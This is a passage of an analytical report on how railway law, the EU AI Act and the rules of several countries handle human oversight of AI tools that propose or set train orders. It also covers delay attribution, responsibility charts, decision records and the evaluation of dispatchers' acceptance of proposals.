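At a meeting on 24 June 2026, member states backed a mandate for the EU Agency for Railways to review the common safety methods, according to *Rapport från möte nr 109 i kommittén för driftskompatibilitet och säkerhet* (2026), a report by Sweden's transport agency, Transportstyrelsen. The review is meant to distinguish significant changes from others more clearly, take account of digitalisation and clarify who is responsible when a railway outsources safety-related tasks. The EU agency is also revising the operating rules and plans to send its recommendation to the Commission in April 2027.

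### When the harm is only delay or unfairness

Train 1234 loses four minutes every time a late express overtakes it. Its operator is protected mainly by Directive 2012/34 on the single European railway area, as amended in 2016, since safety law offers little protection here. Under the directive, infrastructure managers must manage traffic transparently and without discrimination, and the people who make traffic decisions must have no conflicts of interest. A train operator that feels unfairly treated can complain to the rail regulator.

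The rule on conflicts of interest assumes that people make the decisions, but it doesn't require them to approve every train order. When an optimiser is used, the rule should apply above all to whoever sets the weights. Having a dispatcher with no stake in any train operator does little to ensure neutrality if the person who chose the weights earns a bonus when DB's own expresses run on time.

EU law sets no general order of priority for trains during a disturbance. The infrastructure manager sets that order, and in the German example DB InfraGO's own rules most clearly require a human decision. An automatic system could apply the order by itself, but under the present rules only the network coordinator could decide to depart from it.

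### Who pays for the four minutes?

Under the same directive, infrastructure managers must run a performance scheme, which gives them and the train operators a financial reason to avoid delays. The scheme can include penalties, compensation and bonuses. Staff assign each delay to a category, and the category determines whose account it counts against. In the example of 567 and 1234, the categories would work roughly as follows, assuming that a faulty door caused the original delay:

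| What happened | New delay | Category | Counts against |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A door on 567 fails | 567 loses 3 min | fault on a train | operator of 567 |
| The dispatcher accepts the overtaking, and it follows the ranking | 1234 loses 4 min | another late train occupies the track | nobody |
| The dispatcher accepts the overtaking, but it breaks the ranking | 1234 loses 4 min | wrong use of the priority rules | infrastructure manager |
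| The dispatcher rejects the overtaking, and keeping the order follows the ranking | 567 loses 6 min more | consequence of the train's own lateness | nobody |

There is no delay category for software. If an accepted proposal breaks the ranking, the delay counts against the infrastructure manager, whether the dispatcher misread the situation or the program had the wrong weights. At an invented rate of €20 a minute, a four-minute delay would cost the manager €80. The manager could recover the money from a software supplier only if their contract or general law allowed it.

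If the proposal follows the ranking, the operator of 1234 normally bears its own loss, even though its train was on time. Because one of the trains had to wait, the delay counts against nobody. Britain instead usually attributes knock-on delay to the incident that started it, so the operator of 567 could also have to pay for the four minutes that 1234 loses.

The categories also give the infrastructure manager a financial incentive to record a mistake in applying the ranking as an unavoidable knock-on delay, and its own staff usually make the first classification. The directive requires a quick procedure for disputes, but the operator of train 1234 can use it effectively only if it can find out why its train had to wait.

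A new EU regulation on railway capacity will change part of this framework. According to Transportstyrelsen, Sweden wanted the Commission to clarify how the regulation's dates, including one in March 2028, fit with the technical rules for exchanging data. The Commission's 2023 proposal also covered traffic management during disruption, so the rules on priority may become more uniform.

### Britain: existing duties applied to AI

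Britain kept the EU method for assessing changes after Brexit. RSSB updated the legal references in its *Guidance on the Common Safety Method for Risk Evaluation and Assessment* without materially changing the advice, and plans to review it again in late 2026, after an updated regulation appears. Separate safety regulations from 2006 require railway companies to have a safety management system. They also require anyone in charge of safety-critical work, which includes signalling, to make sure that the people doing it are competent, fit and not too tired. These duties would apply to a signaller who supervises software, but they don't determine how much the software may do. Under British rules, automatic route setting has requested routes without a signaller's approval for decades.

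The regulator, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), is keeping to this approach for AI. In its *Safe AI Innovation Action Plan 2026* (2026), ORR describes its task as giving companies regulatory clarity "within established statutory frameworks". The trade site Railway News reports in *ORR Launches Safe AI Innovation Action Plan 2026* that ORR will update its guidance on the safety regulations and the assessment method without creating a parallel set of rules for AI. The plan also covers data use and possible controlled trials, according to Railway Pro's *The UK is laying the groundwork for AI in the rail sector*. In its press release *Regulator sets action plan for safe adoption of AI* (2026), ORR promised to clarify the safety risks of AI and its expectations by the end of September 2026.

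An advantage of using existing law is that engineers and inspectors already know it. But it has never required anyone to measure how well a signaller reviews software whose failures would normally cause only delay. New guidance could recommend such measurements without changing the law.

Britain is also creating Great British Railways, a public body that will run both the tracks and many of the trains. ORR published guiding principles for the new body's health and safety management system in April 2026. A single organisation could more easily connect track and crew data, which ADA-PMB lacks. But freight companies and other independent operators would have more reason to ask who sets the weights, because the body deciding the train order would also run trains that compete with theirs.

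### The United States: a certificate for the dispatcher

American federal law focuses more on the individual. A 2024 Federal Railroad Administration rule requires railroads to certify their dispatchers after checking their knowledge, eyesight, hearing and safety record. The agency reviews each railroad's certification programme, and the railroad must revoke a dispatcher's certificate for certain serious violations. A separate law limits dispatchers to nine hours on duty in any 24 at offices with two or more shifts.

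These rules help to ensure that a competent and rested person is at the desk. They don't require that person to choose the train order without software, or to spend a minimum time on each suggestion. Under these rules, a dispatcher won't normally lose their certificate for a poor train order, but could lose it for acting on a suggestion and letting a train onto track closed for maintenance. The software supplier holds no certificate, so it doesn't face this penalty.

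AAR, the freight industry's trade body, states that dispatchers "remain in control of coordinating train movements". This describes how the industry sees the work and creates no legal duty. The statement appears in a passage about Positive Train Control, which can stop a train, not in the passage about software that suggests routes and train orders. It would still be formally true if dispatchers accepted every suggestion.

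### China: guidance in preparation

China's National Railway Administration announced on 20 August 2026 that it would issue guidance on promoting "AI + railway" development. 安 (2026) reports in *人工智能+铁路应用场景，国家铁路局有新动作* that the administration wants more AI in transport operations, construction, equipment, maintenance and regulation. It also plans to support research on autonomous trains.

The safety examples in the announcement come from the trackside. Railways have connected 56,000 cameras along high-speed lines to a monitoring platform that helps to detect people and objects on the track. They had dealt with almost 310,000 valid alarms by April 2026. Other systems warn maintenance workers of approaching trains. The reported plans contain nothing on whether a dispatcher must approve a train order proposed by software. The guidance could still include such a rule, but so far the administration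 has presented AI as a way to make railways safer and more efficient and has paid little attention to how staff should control it.

### What "meaningful human control" amounts to

Railway law covers part of what the theory of meaningful human control requires, although the phrase "meaningful human control" does not appear in the regulation on assessing changes or in the Railway Safety Directive's articles on responsibilities and safety management. The theory's tracing condition requires a person who understands the system, recognises their responsibility and can act on it. Railway law similarly requires companies to assign safety responsibilities and to give the people who hold them competence, authority and resources. It also makes the company responsible for the tool as a whole.

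Railway law gives less support to the tracking condition, which requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons. Safety law covers reasons connected with accidents, and the equal treatment rules protect the train operators. Neither gives comparable protection to the 40 passengers who would miss the last bus, although passenger-rights law may entitle them to assistance or a refund afterwards.

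These railway rules would allow an infrastructure manager to let software decide the order of trains within the normal ranking without asking a dispatcher each time. The manager would still have to control the safety risks, treat train operators equally and keep a signaller in charge of movements outside the interlocking's protection. Any general duty to have a person oversee the software would have to come from elsewhere, such as the EU AI Act.

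## Does AI law add a duty of human oversight?

The EU AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence adopted in 2024, requires human oversight only for systems it classifies as high-risk. A tool that proposes train orders to a dispatcher is probably not high-risk under the Act. Even when a railway system is clearly high-risk, the duty does not apply to it directly, because the Act leaves railways largely to railway legislation.

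### What the Act would require in a control centre

Article 14 of the Act concerns the provider, meaning the company that develops a system or has it developed. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively during use, in a way that suits the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. The people who oversee it must be able to do five things:

| Article 14: the overseer must be able to | What this could mean for a dispatcher |
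| --- | --- |
| understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves oddly | the dispatcher knows that the tool ignores crews, and can see that a train position is five minutes old |
| stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much | training includes convincing proposals that are wrong |
| interpret the output correctly | the screen shows which trains lose time and what the plan assumes |
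| decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | the dispatcher can keep the existing order, or cancel an overtaking before train 1234 enters the side track |
| intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | the dispatcher can switch off automatic route requests without leaving half a plan in force |

The stop requirement in the last row is harder to satisfy than it looks. If the software has put train 1234 into the side track and somebody stops the software before it sends train 567 past, both trains wait. A usable stop function would also have to show the dispatcher which moves the software had started but not finished.

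Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every decision. Software that sets routes by itself could comply if the signaller could follow what it was doing and stop it. But an "accept or reject" button covers only the fourth row. A dispatcher who has 20 seconds to review a plan affecting 40 trains can disregard the plan but probably can't interpret it.

The Act's wording on automation bias is fairly weak. It specifically mentions systems that give people recommendations, as rescheduling tools do, but requires only that overseers can remain aware of the bias. A provider might try to comply by putting a warning in the manual, but there is little reason to think this would help dispatchers catch more bad proposals. The word "effectively" supports a stricter reading, under which the provider would have to test whether people notice errors, although the Act sets no minimum rate for catching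 them.

Article 26 covers the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), a post on a legal blog, describes the deployer's duties as managing the risks of practical use, for example by assigning competent people to oversee the system. Those people also need training and authority, and the deployer must support them. In a control centre, authority would mean that dispatchers can reject a proposal without first asking a manager. Support could mean a second dispatcher on a stormy evening. Neither Article 26 nor Article 14, which requires effective oversight, mentions how much time overseers need, so a dispatcher who gets 20 seconds per proposal would have to argue that this prevents effective oversight or is inadequate support.

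Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and suspend its use if it may present a risk. For example, if the manual warns that the tool is unreliable when many crews are out of place, the control centre can't simply leave it running when a storm displaces crews. Deployers must keep any system logs they control for at least six months, and tell affected staff and their representatives about the system before introducing it at work.

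These duties fall on the organisation. A dispatcher who uses the tool as an employee is not the deployer. DB InfraGO would be both provider and deployer of ADA-PMB.

### How a railway tool can fall outside these duties

The Act applies to software only if it is an "AI system", which must infer from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Whether ADA-PMB meets this definition is debatable. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude some software that uses machine learning only to speed up established optimisation methods, and ADA-PMB's learned hints do something similar. However, the amending law of July 2026 includes search and optimisation in a list of AI technologies for the bodies that certify AI systems, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an online copy of the official text.

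An AI system can be high-risk in two ways. One is through Annex III, a list of sensitive uses. Its entry on critical infrastructure covers safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but does not mention railways. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that "road traffic" means surface roads, and that the entry applies only to bodies, such as road authorities, that a member state has identified as critical.

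Level crossings are a borderline case that neither the draft guidelines nor the Commission's online examples address. If a road authority used AI to change traffic lights near a crossing so that cars don't queue on the tracks, that would plausibly count as road traffic. It is harder to classify an infrastructure manager's camera system that holds a railway signal at red when a car is stuck on the crossing, because the infrastructure manager is not a road authority.

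Annex III could still apply to a control centre through its employment entry, which covers AI systems that providers intend for monitoring and evaluating workers' performance. If a rescheduling tool also used AI to score dispatchers on how often they rejected its proposals, Articles 14 and 26 would probably apply to the scoring. The Act would then give dispatchers more protection against a bad appraisal than it gives passengers against a bad train order.

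The other way is through Annex I, which lists EU product laws in two sections. The Act's requirements apply more or less in full to products covered by Section A. Section B includes Directive 2016/797, the Interoperability Directive, which sets the technical and approval rules for EU railways. For high-risk systems covered by Section B, the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), keeps only the classification rule, a new article on testing and the Act's closing provisions, so Articles 14 and 26 do not apply.

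One of those closing provisions is meant to bring the requirements into railway law indirectly. It adds one sentence to the Interoperability Directive, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Article 106*. When the Commission adopts new technical specifications that concern AI safety components, it must take into account the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act. That section includes Article 14. The deployer's duties are in Article 26, in the next section, so the Commission has no such obligation for them.

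Taking Article 14 into account is also weaker than adopting it. The Commission could consider the article and conclude that existing signalling rules do enough. The sentence changes only the Interoperability Directive. The method that companies use to assess the safety of a change comes under the Railway Safety Directive, which the Act does not amend, so the current review of that method can be done without considering Article 14.

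Oddly, Article 14 would apply to an AI safety component in a cable car but not to a similar one on a railway, because cable cars are in Section A. The Act's rule on AI literacy requires companies to take measures to help their staff understand the AI they use, including ordinary AI systems. Read literally, the Act therefore also has the odd effect of requiring such measures for a low-risk dispatching tool but not for a high-risk railway system in Section B.

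### Three systems, one classification

A system is high-risk through Annex I only if it is a product covered by one of the listed laws, or a safety component of such a product, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product.

A safety component either has a safety function or endangers health, safety or property if it fails. The 2026 amendment specifies that a component has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce such risks. It also adds two paragraphs that matter for railways. Under these, software that people use solely for non-safety aspects of tasks such as performance optimisation, service efficiency or automation is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

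The draft guidelines appeared on 19 May 2026, two months before the amendment, and quote the old definition. Their interpretation of "safety function" is worded nearly the same as the new text, so the difference matters less. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026), from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, reports that the Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of 2026. None seems to have appeared by early October.

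Suppose software proposes that one train overtake another, and the dispatcher can accept or reject the proposal. The software is probably not a safety component. Its provider intends it to reduce delay, so it has no safety function. If it proposes a poor order, the signaller and the interlocking still protect the trains from unsafe movements. The European Commission requires more than a theoretical possibility of harm, and it does not count inconvenience or minor loss of service as a danger.

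The answer could change if the tool proposed movements outside the interlocking's protection. The supplier's description of the tool also matters. On the European Commission's reading, if the brochure recommends the tool for keeping traffic safe during signal failures, excluding that use in the contract won't be enough.

The closest official example comes from electricity. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a web page of examples for Annex III, does not class a tool as high-risk if it warns a grid control centre of likely faults. The tool only adds to the operator's options, and a false warning doesn't cause a power cut. A proposal to a dispatcher seems very similar. But the same page treats software as high-risk if it detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about matters such as load distribution or shutdowns. The two cases are hard to distinguish, so a supplier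 would be unwise to rely only on the argument that its software merely gives advice.

The European Commission states that a provider can't make an Annex III system low-risk just by requiring human involvement. Under Annex I, the signaller's check might reduce the danger from a failure, but the provider would need some evidence that the check works.

Software that sets routes by itself carries out the overtaking without waiting for approval. Its purpose is still punctuality, and the amendment lists automation among the uses that don't make something a safety component. With the interlocking in use, a wrong route request would normally only cause a delay.

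However, the interlocking checks whether a route is free and properly set, not whether the train is suitable for it. If the software used wrong data and sent an oversized load towards a low tunnel, the interlocking might still clear the route. Unless another safeguard would reliably stop the train, the software's failure would endanger people, which would make the software a safety component even though its purpose is not safety.

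In the Commission's road examples, software that analyses traffic without changing anything is outside the high-risk group, but AI that adjusts traffic lights is inside it. The AI is included even though traffic-light controllers normally have their own protection against showing green to conflicting streams, much like an interlocking. However, the draft guidelines allow for backup systems when they discuss critical infrastructure, so it is unclear whether an interlocking would change the classification. A railway that wants to let software set routes should probably prepare for a high-risk classification.

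An AI camera system at a level crossing looks for people and vehicles and keeps the signal at red if it detects any. Its purpose is to prevent harm, so it is a safety component even if it never fails. The European Commission gives the similar example of an onboard train system that monitors speed limits and prevents collisions and derailments.

Article 14 would need to be applied carefully here, because a power to override software that is about to do something dangerous can also be used to override software that is preventing danger. At Redcar, the interlocking was preventing a dangerous move before the signaller authorised the train to pass. The Act requires the five abilities only where they are appropriate and proportionate, which leaves room for a rule that nobody may override the camera without first checking the crossing.

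| Question | Proposes train order | Sets routes by itself | Protects a level crossing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does the provider intend it to prevent harm? | no | no | yes |
| Would its failure endanger people? | probably not, if the interlocking is in use | possibly, where the interlocking can't detect the error | yes |
| Is it a safety component? | probably not | uncertain | yes |
| Does the law require an outside body to assess the product? | probably not | possibly, if it counts as part of the signalling | normally yes |
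| Is it high-risk? | probably not | uncertain | yes |
| Do Articles 14 and 26 apply directly? | no | no | **no** |

EU law generally requires an independent body to check trackside signalling and trains before they go into service. It mostly leaves the procedures and equipment for traffic management to the company, which controls them through its safety management system. A proposal window would therefore probably fail the second condition, outside assessment, even if it counted as a safety component.

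### Which dates apply, and has any railway rule followed?

The July 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk rules, mainly because the technical standards were late.

| Date | What starts to apply | Effect on railway traffic control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 February 2025 | the rule on AI literacy, which the EU relaxed in July 2026 | covers a dispatching tool if it is an AI system |
| 27 July 2026 | the amendment and Article 106 | the Commission must consider Article 14 in new specifications for AI safety components |
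| 2 December 2027 | high-risk rules for Annex III | could cover AI that evaluates dispatchers |
| 2 August 2028 | high-risk rules for Annex I | a railway system can be high-risk, but Articles 14 and 26 still don't apply directly |

High-risk systems that are already in use when their date arrives come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly.

No railway rule appears to have taken up the requirements so far. In July 2026, the European Union still expected the laws in Section B to incorporate requirements like those in Articles 8 to 15 "in due course". Article 106 has applied for about ten weeks, and a technical specification takes far longer to revise. The first obvious opportunity to add the requirements is the current revision of the EU's operating rules, which are one of these specifications.

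The 2026 amendment also moved machinery from Section A to Section B, but it obliges the Commission to write matching AI requirements into machinery law in time for 2 August 2028. The Act sets no such deadline for railways, even if the Commission misses the opportunity to add AI requirements to the operating rules.

### Should the Act's rules apply on top of railway law?

UNIFE (2025), the association of Europe's rail suppliers, argued a year before the amendment that railway legislation should deal with AI in trains and infrastructure, because these products already go through strict safety assessment. A second set of rules could duplicate or contradict the existing ones. Developing a train and getting its type authorised can take up to seven years after a customer signs the contract, and production then typically takes another seven to ten. New rules during that period could subject identical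 trains in one fleet to different requirements.

UNIFE also asked for a 24-month pause and a narrower definition of AI that would leave out rule-based control software. The high-risk rules for Annex I start 12 months later than originally planned, and the definition of a safety component is narrower, but the definition of an AI system is unchanged. UNIFE's request for equal treatment of urban rail remains relevant because the technical specifications don't cover metros and trams. Article 106 therefore offers no obvious way to bring oversight requirements to a metro control centre.

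The argument about long production times is persuasive for trains but less so for dispatching software, which a supplier may update several times a year. The argument about duplication is also limited, because existing railway assessments don't necessarily examine how well a person can review an AI system's output. UNIFE accepts AI requirements in principle but wants European standards bodies to write them specifically for railways, with the EU Agency for Railways taking part.

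The case for closing the gap starts from the Act's purpose. The European Union says the Act's requirements address risks peculiar to AI, such as unpredictable behaviour and a lack of transparency, and complement product law without duplicating it. That reasoning seems to apply to trains as much as to cable cars. Passengers also have no reason to expect weaker oversight of AI at a level crossing than at nearby traffic lights.

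The EU could close the gap by writing Article 14 into the railway specifications, which UNIFE might well accept if the wording suited railways. Instead, the Commission can add uses to Annex III without a full new law, if they are risky enough. Adding railways to the entry on critical infrastructure would probably make Articles 14 and 26 apply directly. It would also impose the provider's other obligations, including detailed technical documentation, a declaration of conformity and usually registration.

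Both solutions would help with AI that protects people, but neither would do much for a dispatcher with 20 seconds to judge an overtaking, because Article 106 and the Annex III entry apply only to safety components. A tool that only affects delays isn't one. Extending the full high-risk regime to such a tool would create a lot of paperwork for errors that mostly cause minutes of delay. A railway could get much of the benefit by using the five abilities in Article 14 as a checklist and writing them into its purchase contracts. The European Commission expects that some operators of critical infrastructure may buy systems that meet the high-risk requirements whether or not they have to.

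National railway authorities will need staff who understand AI in any case. Ireland's Commission for Railway Regulation says on its web page *Artificial Intelligence* that it already supervises the market for cableways under the Act and is preparing for a possible wider role in rail. The Irish law that would formalise the country's system of supervision was still to come when the page was written.

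The amendment also lets member states allow providers to test high-risk railway AI under real conditions, to check whether it meets requirements including those of Article 14. The provider must first agree a test plan with the responsible authority. The authority could soon use that power to insist that the test measure how many of the system's errors staff notice, a figure missing from the research on dispatchers and signallers.

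## How can each decision be traced to someone who can answer for it?

Neither railway law nor the AI Act specifies who must explain a decision such as letting train 567 overtake train 1234. But an infrastructure manager can choose that person in advance and keep the records needed for a proper explanation.

### A responsibility chart for one overtaking

*Who is Responsible for What?* (Saager, Kruse and Naumann, 2024), a paper from Germany, adapts a common project-management chart to railway control centres. It breaks the work into tasks and subtasks and, for each task, marks every person or system as responsible, accountable, consulted, informed or not involved. The responsible party does the work. The accountable party makes sure it gets finished, often by approving it. Those consulted check the work before final approval, and those informed are only told about it. Each task should have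 one responsible and one accountable party, preferably not the same, so that one can check the other.

One study's test case is an autonomous train that reaches a stretch of line it can't handle, so a remote operator has to intervene. The study gave each role points, from 4 for responsible down to 1 for informed, and added them up. The remote operator had 111 points and the dispatcher had 104. The task with the most points, validating interference signals, had 18.

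Such totals can help find an overloaded post, but they measure accountability poorly. A task involving ten parties scores 18 points if one is responsible, one accountable, three consulted and five informed. Being informed about four tasks counts as much as carrying one out. Saager and colleagues acknowledge that the points need validating, and they checked their model in only two interviews, with a traffic engineer and a former train driver.

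The chart also works without points. This one covers the proposed overtaking, with invented but plausible posts:

| Task | Responsible | Accountable | Consulted | Informed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Set the weights | optimisation specialists | head of traffic management | train operators, dispatchers | rail regulator |
| Approve a new software release | test team | manager of the tool | dispatchers and signallers who tried it | all desks that use it |
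| Generate the proposal | software | manager of the tool | nobody | dispatcher |
| Accept or reject it | dispatcher | dispatcher | signaller, about local conditions | both train operators |
| Set the route | signaller | signaller | dispatcher, if the signaller disagrees | drivers, through the signals |
| Review the decision afterwards | reviewers from outside the shift | head of quality | dispatcher and signaller | manager of the tool, train operators |

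In two rows, the first two roles are not separated as advised. This is because having a second person approve every overtaking would use up the little time available, and because nobody may interfere with the signaller's safety duties.

The fourth row is the easiest to misuse because it makes the dispatcher accountable even if 30 proposals arrive in an hour and each gets 20 seconds. To avoid formalising this unfair distribution of blame, the railway needs another row that makes the control centre manager accountable for deciding how many proposals each desk receives.

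The chart should also show who held each post and when, because the manager who approved the weights may have left by the time somebody asks about them. If an outside company supplies the software, the contract has to require it to answer questions, because the railway can't create that duty by adding the supplier to its own chart.

### Why software can't be the accountable party

In the third row, the software has a task but a manager answers for it. Saager and colleagues also treat automation as an actor. In their example, the remote operator has to consult the autonomous train before taking over. A train can supply data about its condition, but it can't review the operator's decision as their definition of "consulted" requires. Their definition of "responsible" also includes legal responsibility, so it fits software only if we leave that part out.

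A program can't answer for its decisions as a company can, even though the law holds companies accountable and they aren't human beings either. A company has staff who can explain its decisions, money to pay for harm, and managers who can change its practices after criticism. A program could display an explanation, and the railway could switch it off after a bad decision, but the loss would fall on the railway and its passengers. If the explanation were false, the passengers would still have to question the people who built or approved the program.

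### What to record about each proposal

The manager of the tool can't explain a proposal from three weeks ago without a record of it. For the overtaking, using the planned version of ADA-PMB in which staff accept proposals with a click, the record might look like this:

| Field | Example entry | What someone can check later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data snapshot | 10:05:00, with the age of each train position and the routes already set | whether the program had the right facts |
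| Software | release number, and the hints given to the optimiser | whether a known fault was present |
| Weights | equal for both trains, with the date and post of whoever approved them | who chose the priorities |
| Stated limits | many crews out of place, so outside the tool's intended conditions | whether the tool should have been running |
| Options shown | overtake at the next station, or keep the order | what the dispatcher could choose from |
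| Time available | on screen at 10:06:00, opened at 10:09:00, deadline 10:09:30, six other proposals waiting | how much time the dispatcher really had |
| Choice and reason | accepted at 10:09:20, "no time to check" | whether anyone judged the proposal |
| Signaller's answer | accepted at 10:09:25 | whether there was a second check |
| Result | 1234 five minutes late, 567 three; forecast four and three | how good the forecast was |

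This dispatcher nominally had three and a half minutes but in practice had 20 seconds. The record can show this only if it includes the time at which the dispatcher opened the proposal.

The railway has to store each proposal as the dispatcher saw it, although storing only the snapshot would save space. Repeating the calculation later might not reproduce the proposal, because ADA-PMB's optimiser has a time limit and a faster or busier computer could arrive at a different plan from the same snapshot. The program also adjusts the plan before displaying it. The railway should also record plans that the program withheld and proposals that lapsed, because otherwise nobody can tell later why the dispatcher did nothing.

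The field for stated limits comes from an idea that Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues (2026), in *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, borrow from self-driving cars. Developers define the conditions a system is designed for, and the railway monitors whether it is still operating within them. The researchers, who work for the train manufacturer Alstom, also warn against trusting explanations that a second program produces after a learned model has made its choice. Such an explanation may misrepresent the model's reasoning, for instance when several inputs are closely related. They think only a model that people can understand directly is a safe basis for a trustworthy explanation at present. If the record contains an explanation from a second program, it should also name the method that produced it.

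If the dispatcher changes the plan, the record should also include each step between the original plan and the final one. *Guided Exploration of Iterative Schedule Modifications* (2026) describes a prototype for assigning locomotives and trainsets to services. The prototype keeps a branching history of planners' changes and lets them compare two options by predicted delay, maintenance and empty running before making a change. A dispatcher has far less time than these planners, but software could save the same kind of history automatically.

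ADA-PMB's anonymous thumbs up or down can't replace this record. Developers can learn which kinds of proposals annoy dispatchers if enough of them use the buttons, and anonymity probably makes the ratings more honest. But a thumbs down doesn't show whether the dispatcher rejected the proposal or followed it reluctantly, and nobody can ask the dispatcher why. Ten negative ratings may come from ten dispatchers or from one. The railway should probably keep the buttons as a separate way to complain.

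### How Britain traces a train order now

British railways already trace delays caused by decisions about train order, including those made by software. The Delay Attribution Board's *Delay Attribution Principles and Rules* (2025) has a separate flow chart for areas with automatic route setting or a traffic management system. Staff check whether the train's schedule was in the system, whether the details were correct and whether someone could have reduced the delay by stepping in. They may then record an upload or system error, or attribute the delay to the signaller or the control room, depending on which system was in use and who controlled the train order.

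Delays in these categories all count against Network Rail, so a train operator can find out which organisation answers for the delay. The operator can't tell from the category who chose the weights or approved the software. A delay can also count against Network Rail when the signaller correctly followed the general instructions but the opposite train order would have caused less delay.

### Acceptance rates, decision times and rejected proposals

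A railway that keeps such records can also look for patterns across thousands of decisions. The acceptance rate is the obvious starting point, but it needs to take workload into account. In an invented example, dispatchers accept 70% of proposals in quiet periods and 90% in busy ones:

| | Quiet-period proposals | Busy-period proposals | Accepted in total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March | 800 | 200 | 740 of 1,000 |
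| April | 400 | 600 | 820 of 1,000 |

The overall acceptance rate rises from 74% to 82% because April has more busy periods, although dispatchers behave the same way in both months. Separating the periods avoids mistaking the rise for a change in behavior, but it doesn't explain why dispatchers accept more when they are busy. They may have stopped checking, or the program may be more useful in heavy traffic.

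Decision time is also an unreliable sign of how carefully a dispatcher reviewed a proposal. Someone who clicks "accept" after eight seconds may be an experienced dispatcher who recognised a familiar overtaking, or may not have read the proposal. A three-minute decision may include two minutes on the telephone about another train. If managers set a minimum of 30 seconds, some dispatchers will wait 30 seconds before clicking. Managers would learn more by checking whether dispatchers spend longer on unusual proposals and whether they catch wrong ones in simulator tests.

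The delays that follow a rejected proposal don't show on their own whether the dispatcher was right to reject it. If the dispatcher keeps the order and train 567 ends up nine minutes late, the record contains that delay and a forecast of a smaller one, but nobody knows how late the trains would actually have been if 567 had overtaken.

### Learning from a train order that never happened

Bail decisions raise a similar difficulty, which researchers call the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that if a judge keeps a defendant in custody, nobody can observe whether that person would have come to court if released. Because judges choose whom to release, the cases with known outcomes aren't a fair sample.

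A more general problem in dispatching, which *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) treats separately, is that we see only the outcome of the decision that was made. When the dispatcher accepts the overtaking, we don't know what the delay would have been under the old order. Comparing the result with the timetable doesn't tell us, because the train might have recovered anyway.

This can mislead a railway that is considering removing the dispatcher. Suppose the dispatcher accepts 80 of 100 proposals, which save two minutes each, and rejects 20 that would each have added ten minutes of delay. Even with perfect measurement of the savings, a study of the accepted proposals would show a gain of 160 minutes and no failures. If the software then carried out all 100, the 20 bad ones would add 200 minutes of delay, and the gain would become a net loss of 40 minutes. A good record under human review is therefore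 weak evidence for letting the software act alone.

Differences between dispatchers can help show how accepting proposals affects delay. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026), a study of patients after cardiac arrest, cites a 2017 method that uses such differences between decision-makers. Suppose two dispatchers each handle 100 similar conflicts. One accepts 90 proposals and has 480 minutes of total delay, while the other accepts 70 and has 500. If the first accepts every proposal the second would have accepted, and nothing else differs, the 20 extra acceptances saved an average of one minute each.

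However, dispatchers' circumstances can differ in many ways. One dispatcher may work more Monday mornings or have better contacts in the train operators' control rooms. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) examines cases where the decision-maker knows something that isn't in the data. Without further assumptions, its method can sometimes give only a range of possible answers. A single figure requires assuming, among other things, that the recorded facts account for which outcomes are missing. Asking dispatchers for their reasons makes that assumption a little more plausible.

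If every dispatcher rejects proposals to stop heavy trains on the wet gradient, the railway can't compare dispatchers' decisions or see how those stops would have turned out. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, suggest using such agreement between experts to fill in some of the missing outcomes. The railway could provisionally treat the rejected proposals as wrong, but this could be a mistake if the dispatchers all learned the same outdated rule from the same instructor.

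The railway could decide at random whether to show proposals that would save almost nothing. The trains whose proposals were shown would then be comparable with those whose proposals were not, and a wrong choice would do little harm. The result would apply only to near-ties, not to cases such as a heavy train on a gradient.

### What simulation can add

A simulator can run both train orders from the 10:05 snapshot, repeating each with slightly different station stops and driving styles. If overtaking comes out better in only 60 of 100 runs, the dispatcher who rejected it made a defensible choice, even if the original forecast showed a clear saving.

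The railway should first simulate the order the dispatcher chose and compare the result with what happened. Suppose 567 finished nine minutes late, but the simulation has it six minutes late. That three-minute error is larger than the two-minute difference between the options, so the simulator can't show which was better. Even if the simulation matches what happened, the simulation of the other option may be wrong. A simulator that shares ADA-PMB's data on gradients and crews will repeat the errors in that data, and it also has to guess what the dispatcher would have done next.

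British reviewers already face this question when signallers have only general instructions on train order. The Delay Attribution Board asks them to consider whether anyone can demonstrate what would have happened with the opposite order, whether the signaller could realistically have allowed for later events, and whether someone from the control location can explain why another option wasn't taken. They also consider whether the decision would have seemed appropriate if a single company had run all the trains, which is a simple test of neutrality that needs no simulator.

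Reviewers' judgement can also vary. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation: Not all misses are alike* (2025) reports three experiments in which people audited a program that detects people near trains. The researchers varied how often the program erred, what kind of mistakes it made and how participants gave their ratings. Someone reviewing dispatching decisions might likewise forgive a plausible mistake more easily than a strange one that causes the same delay, so the railway should set the criteria for judging mistakes before anyone sees the results.

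### RSSB's principles and AI4REALNET's indicators

Published frameworks can help a railway to decide what else to check. Britain's RSSB has drawn up seven human factors principles for AI. Leach, McCulloch and Arnes, in *Human factors principles for the design and operation of artificial intelligence*, describe how its team reviewed 187 papers, mainly on cars, healthcare and aviation, where AI is more established than in British rail. The team then tested a draft in interviews with experts in AI, rail or human factors from Britain and elsewhere in Europe. The principles are:

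- user empowerment, so that AI supports people's strengths and makes up for their limitations
- ongoing capability development, to keep staff competent as the AI changes
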